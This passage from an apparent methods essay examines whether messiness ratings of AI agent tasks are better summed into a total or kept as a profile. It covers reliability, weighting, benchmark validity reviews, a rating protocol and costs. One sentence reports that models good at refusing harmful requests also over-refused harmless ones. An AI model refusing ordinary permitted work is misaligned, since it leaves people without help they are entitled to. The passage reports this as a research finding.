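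The reflective model does fit the ratings that three people give the same dimension of the same task. All three are responding to the same thing, so their ratings should agree.

Dropping items from a formative index on statistical grounds is risky. Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer surveyed 173 firms and built an index of how much firms invest in forecasting their exports from ten questions. They removed questions that contributed little, leaving four, and the share of variance explained fell only from 45% to 41%. They then checked that the four still covered the subject, because questions about managers alone would have measured something else. An evaluator who deletes every dimension that fails to predict the success of this year's agents could end up measuring those agents' weaknesses instead of how ill-structured the tasks are.

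Some researchers reject the formative model altogether. *The fallacy of formative measurement* (2011) argues that it rests on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are "difficult to defend". An evaluator can accept much of this criticism and still publish a total, as long as nobody treats the total as a cause. A total of 3 out of 12 explains very little about why an agent failed, but a single dimension can explain it, for example if the agent couldn't tell whether its change had worked.

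Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) add that nobody can justify treating a construct as formative without considering the outcomes it will be used with. So probably no single set of weights for task structure suits every use. Someone deciding how many human graders to hire should care almost entirely about success criteria, while someone predicting agents' failures may need to weight feedback more heavily.

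### What a sum is good for

The practical case for a total is strongest when there are few tasks. If each of the six dimensions has three levels, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible profiles but only 13 possible totals. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. With so few tasks, a time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and most of the 729 profiles would have no tasks.

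A total also needs only one statistical test. With 200 tasks, a correlation between the total and agents' success must reach about 0.14 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the evaluator tests six dimensions separately and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, each correlation must reach about 0.19. With 25 factors, the threshold is about 0.22. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that the correction is stricter than necessary when the factors are correlated.

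People often say that adding items reduces noise, but this depends on how far the dimensions rise and fall together. Suppose there are $k$ dimensions, each rated with reliability $r$, and their true values have an average correlation of $c$. If the dimensions vary equally and the errors are independent, the reliability of the total is

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{r\,[1+(k-1)c]}{r\,[1+(k-1)c] + 1 - r}$$

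With six dimensions and $r = 0.5$, the total has a reliability of 0.86 if the dimensions are perfectly correlated and 0.71 if $c$ is 0.3. If the dimensions are unrelated, the reliability stays at 0.5, because each one adds as much error as information. The noise argument is therefore strongest when the dimensions are nearly redundant, which is also when a profile adds the least information.

### What a sum hides

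Two invented tasks can each be rated on every dimension from 0 (missing or disputed) to 2 (stated and usable). In one, an agent chooses the winner of a poetry prize from 40 entries, and the judges who will review its choice have no shared standard. In the other, an agent must find a leak in a town's water network by closing valves remotely. The map of the pipes is missing and nobody has said which valves the agent may close, but a pressure gauge shows immediately whether it has isolated the leak.

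| Dimension | Poetry prize | Water leak |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | 2 | 0 |
| Goal | 2 | 2 |
| Permitted actions | 2 | 0 |
| Success criteria | 0 | 2 |
| Feedback | 0 | 2 |
| Stability | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The two tasks have the same total but need different remedies. The water company could fix the water leak task by finding the map and sending a list of valves. For the poetry prize, the judges would first have to agree on what they value. An agent that became much better at asking for documents would improve on the water leak but probably not on the prize, and an evaluator who had only the totals couldn't explain why.

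The tie also depends on the weights. If success criteria and feedback counted double, the poetry prize would still score 8 but the water leak would score 12. Even when every item has equal weight, whoever writes the list decides how much each subject counts by choosing how many items to give it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of intelligence. METR's checklist similarly has four factors about scoring and none specifically about whether the goal is clear.

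Items with equal weights can still affect the total score unequally, a problem that *Purely analytic composites* (2026) addresses. A yes-or-no factor present in a share $p$ of tasks has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a factor in half the tasks and about 0.05 for one in 5% of them. If the factors are independent, the more common one contributes about five times as much to the variance of the total. The evaluator could instead estimate weights from agents' results, but with 200 tasks the estimates would be noisy, and they would change with each generation of models.

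Yes-or-no items also don't record differences of degree. A request that omits one minor preference and a request that says only "make it better" can both get one point for not stating how the work will be scored.

Finally, the factors in a count may not each change a task's difficulty by the same amount. Suppose an agent makes the search page fast enough in 20% of attempts when it has neither a target nor a timer. A target alone raises this to 30%, a timer alone raises it to 35%, and the two together raise it to 80%. The first improvement adds 10 or 15 percentage points and the second adds 45 or 50, because a timer is most useful to an agent that knows what number to aim for. So a task with a messiness score of 6 isn't necessarily twice as messy as a task with a score of 3, even though it has twice as many factors.

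An evaluator can combine ratings without adding them. The 2026 factor analysis counted a task as allowing step-by-step improvement only if it met three conditions: the agent can estimate its score, it is unlikely to hit a dead end, and the scoring rewards small gains. Such rules make sense when missing one condition makes the others unhelpful, although the analysis found only small effects for the combined factors it described as most promising. FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, adds up weighted criteria but gives a zero if the work fails any essential one. An evaluator could similarly flag every task that has no usable success criteria, whatever its total.

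### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

Benchmark builders face the same choice when they score models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. About 61% of the benchmarks defined that property as a composite of several abilities. *Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring such abilities separately, but accepts that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

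These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an average kappa of 0.52. The advice to separate components comes from the reviewers' judgment, not from an experiment showing that separate scores lead to better conclusions.

Agentic coding benchmarks still rely heavily on single numbers. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, studied nine benchmarks that AI companies had recently used to present their models. Six of the eight with enough information to tell reported just one measure, usually the share of tasks passed. Of the seven whose task data they could examine, only two recorded difficulty, one as an expert's estimate of completion time and the other as a yes-or-no label for hard tasks. Unless someone rates the tasks afterwards, readers can't check whether a model improved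 on vague tasks or only on clear ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. They also found that models good at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse too many harmless ones. Adding a score for refusing harmful requests to a score for answering harmless ones could give the same total to a model that refuses nearly everything and a model that refuses almost nothing.

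Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations don't prove a measure is bad. They mention the Apgar score, a formative index that combines five signs of a newborn's health, which need not correlate. Doctors find the score useful, but they can also see which sign is low, and a baby with a weak pulse needs different help from one with poor muscle tone.

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by using statistics to find the main factor behind a set of ratings, but that factor may not be how ill-structured the tasks are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that when researchers looked for hidden abilities behind benchmark scores, the main factor largely reflected the models' size. In ratings of tasks, the main factor could easily be length, because messier tasks tend to take longer.

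For a formative index, checking coverage matters more than checking whether the items correlate, because no method of combining items can make up for a missing one. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, a capability that regulators care about.

### Rating the slow search page

The following protocol, applied here to version B of the search-page job, produces a profile first and a total only as a secondary summary.

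The evaluator begins by describing the intended solver. In this example, the solver is a competent web engineer from outside the company who has eight hours, the shop's code, and a private copy of the site with steady simulated traffic. The engineer can't open the support inbox or question the manager. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers is good evidence that such context matters. No one has tested whether a written description of the solver makes raters agree more.

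Next, the evaluator defines levels for each dimension and gives an example of each. For feedback, 0 could be a forecast that nobody can check until next year, 1 a measurement that roughly tracks the final score, and 2 a free test identical to the one that decides the score. The evidence for this step is mixed. The ADeLe scales and the SWE-bench clarity scale both explain what each level means, but people agreed well when rating with the former and poorly with the latter.

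Three engineers who haven't seen any agent's results then rate the task alone. Averaging several raters has solid mathematical support. Hiding the results is a proposal, but a cheap one. Their ratings might look like this:

| Dimension | Ratings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | 1, 1, 1 | The code is supplied but the complaints aren't |
| Goal | 1, 1, 0 | The request names the page but not which delay to remove |
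| Permitted actions | 0, 0, 2 | Nobody has mentioned server costs or out-of-date results |
| Success criteria | 0, 0, 0 | There is no target, and speed isn't ranked against anything else |
| Feedback | 1, 1, 1 | The engineer can time the page but not measure how it feels |
| Stability | 2, 2, 2 | Nobody else changes the private copy |

The third engineer gave permitted actions a 2 because anything is allowed on a private copy. The other two were thinking about what the shop would accept on the real site. Averaging the three ratings to 0.67 would hide this difference in interpretation. The evaluator should rewrite the definition to specify whether it refers to the private copy or the real site, then test it on new tasks.

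The evaluator reports agreement separately for each dimension, across the whole suite. Caban's survey supports this, because agreement varied between questions and a pooled figure would have hidden how much.

A further check, only proposed here, adapts the method behind Desai and colleagues' study and treats each rater as a separate measuring instrument. Suppose one engineer's ratings of feedback and goal correlate at 0.7, but that engineer's feedback ratings correlate at only 0.2 with a colleague's goal ratings. Much of the 0.7 then probably comes from the engineer's general impression of each task rather than a real link between feedback and goal.

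Last, the evaluator changes one dimension at a time and runs agents on each version. Experiments that hid details or made feedback unclear are good evidence that this method works for instructions and feedback, but applying it to the other dimensions is a proposal. For the search page, the evaluator could make four versions: the original, one with a two-second target, one with a timer, and one with both. The evaluator should score every version by the same standard. If the gain from both changes is close to the sum of the separate gains, adding the two ratings is reasonable. If it is much larger, as in the invented example with the 80% success rate, the total is misleading.

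### The cost for 200 tasks

Kwa and colleagues put the cost of an expert engineer at $143.61 an hour, based on average pay at one level at Google. The estimate below uses that rate and assumes the number of hours and a price of $10 per agent run.

| Step | Support | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the solver | Evidence that context matters; effect on agreement untested | 14 hours | $2,000 |
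| Define the levels and try them on 20 tasks | Mixed evidence | 40 hours | $5,700 |
| Have three raters rate every task without seeing results | Evidence for averaging; hiding results is a proposal | 150 hours | $21,500 |
| Report agreement for each dimension | Evidence | 10 hours | $1,400 |
| Make four versions of 20 tasks and run each six times | Evidence for instructions and feedback; a proposal for the rest | 90 hours and 480 runs | $17,700 |

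The total is about $48,000. The most uncertain assumption is that a rater needs 15 minutes per task. METR's contractors took 8 minutes to score a finished piece of code, and *FinProBench* (2026) reports about 35 minutes to write a scoring guide for one financial task, down from about four hours. The total would fall to about $38,000 at 8 minutes per rating and rise to about $77,000 at 35 minutes. If a language model rated the whole suite and people rated only 50 tasks to check it, the evaluator would save about $16,000 of the $48,000, not counting the cost of the model.

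Twenty tasks are enough for the last step only if the effects are large. With success rates near 50% and six runs per version, the estimated effect of one change has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points from random variation between runs alone. For the test of whether the gains from two changes add together, the margin is about 18 points. An evaluator with less money should probably edit more tasks along a single dimension instead of making four versions of each.
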